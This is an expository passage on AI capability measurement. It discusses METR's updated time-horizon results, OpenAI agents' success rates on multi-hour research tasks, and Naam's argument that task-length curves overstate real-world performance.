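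*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But when asked to design new tests for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is more evidence that difficulty has several scales, since the need for judgement seems to make a task harder for models in a way that its length doesn't reflect.

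Figures from inside AI companies support this too. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that by October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. Success rates varied much more by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing software that serves models to users. Task length may explain some of that difference.

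The drop from 46% to 35% is small for a doubling in length, so this curve is shallow too. If we extend it to shorter tasks, it reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gets the same figure for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at four hours, slightly above the figure used here, and concludes that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do in real work.

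Part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. Naam notes that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A four-hour task on METR's scale could then take a specialist 24 minutes. If specialists were ten times faster at everything, the whole curve would move to shorter times, but its steepness and the order of the tasks would stay the same. If their speedup varied from task to task, the order could change too, even though both groups are human.
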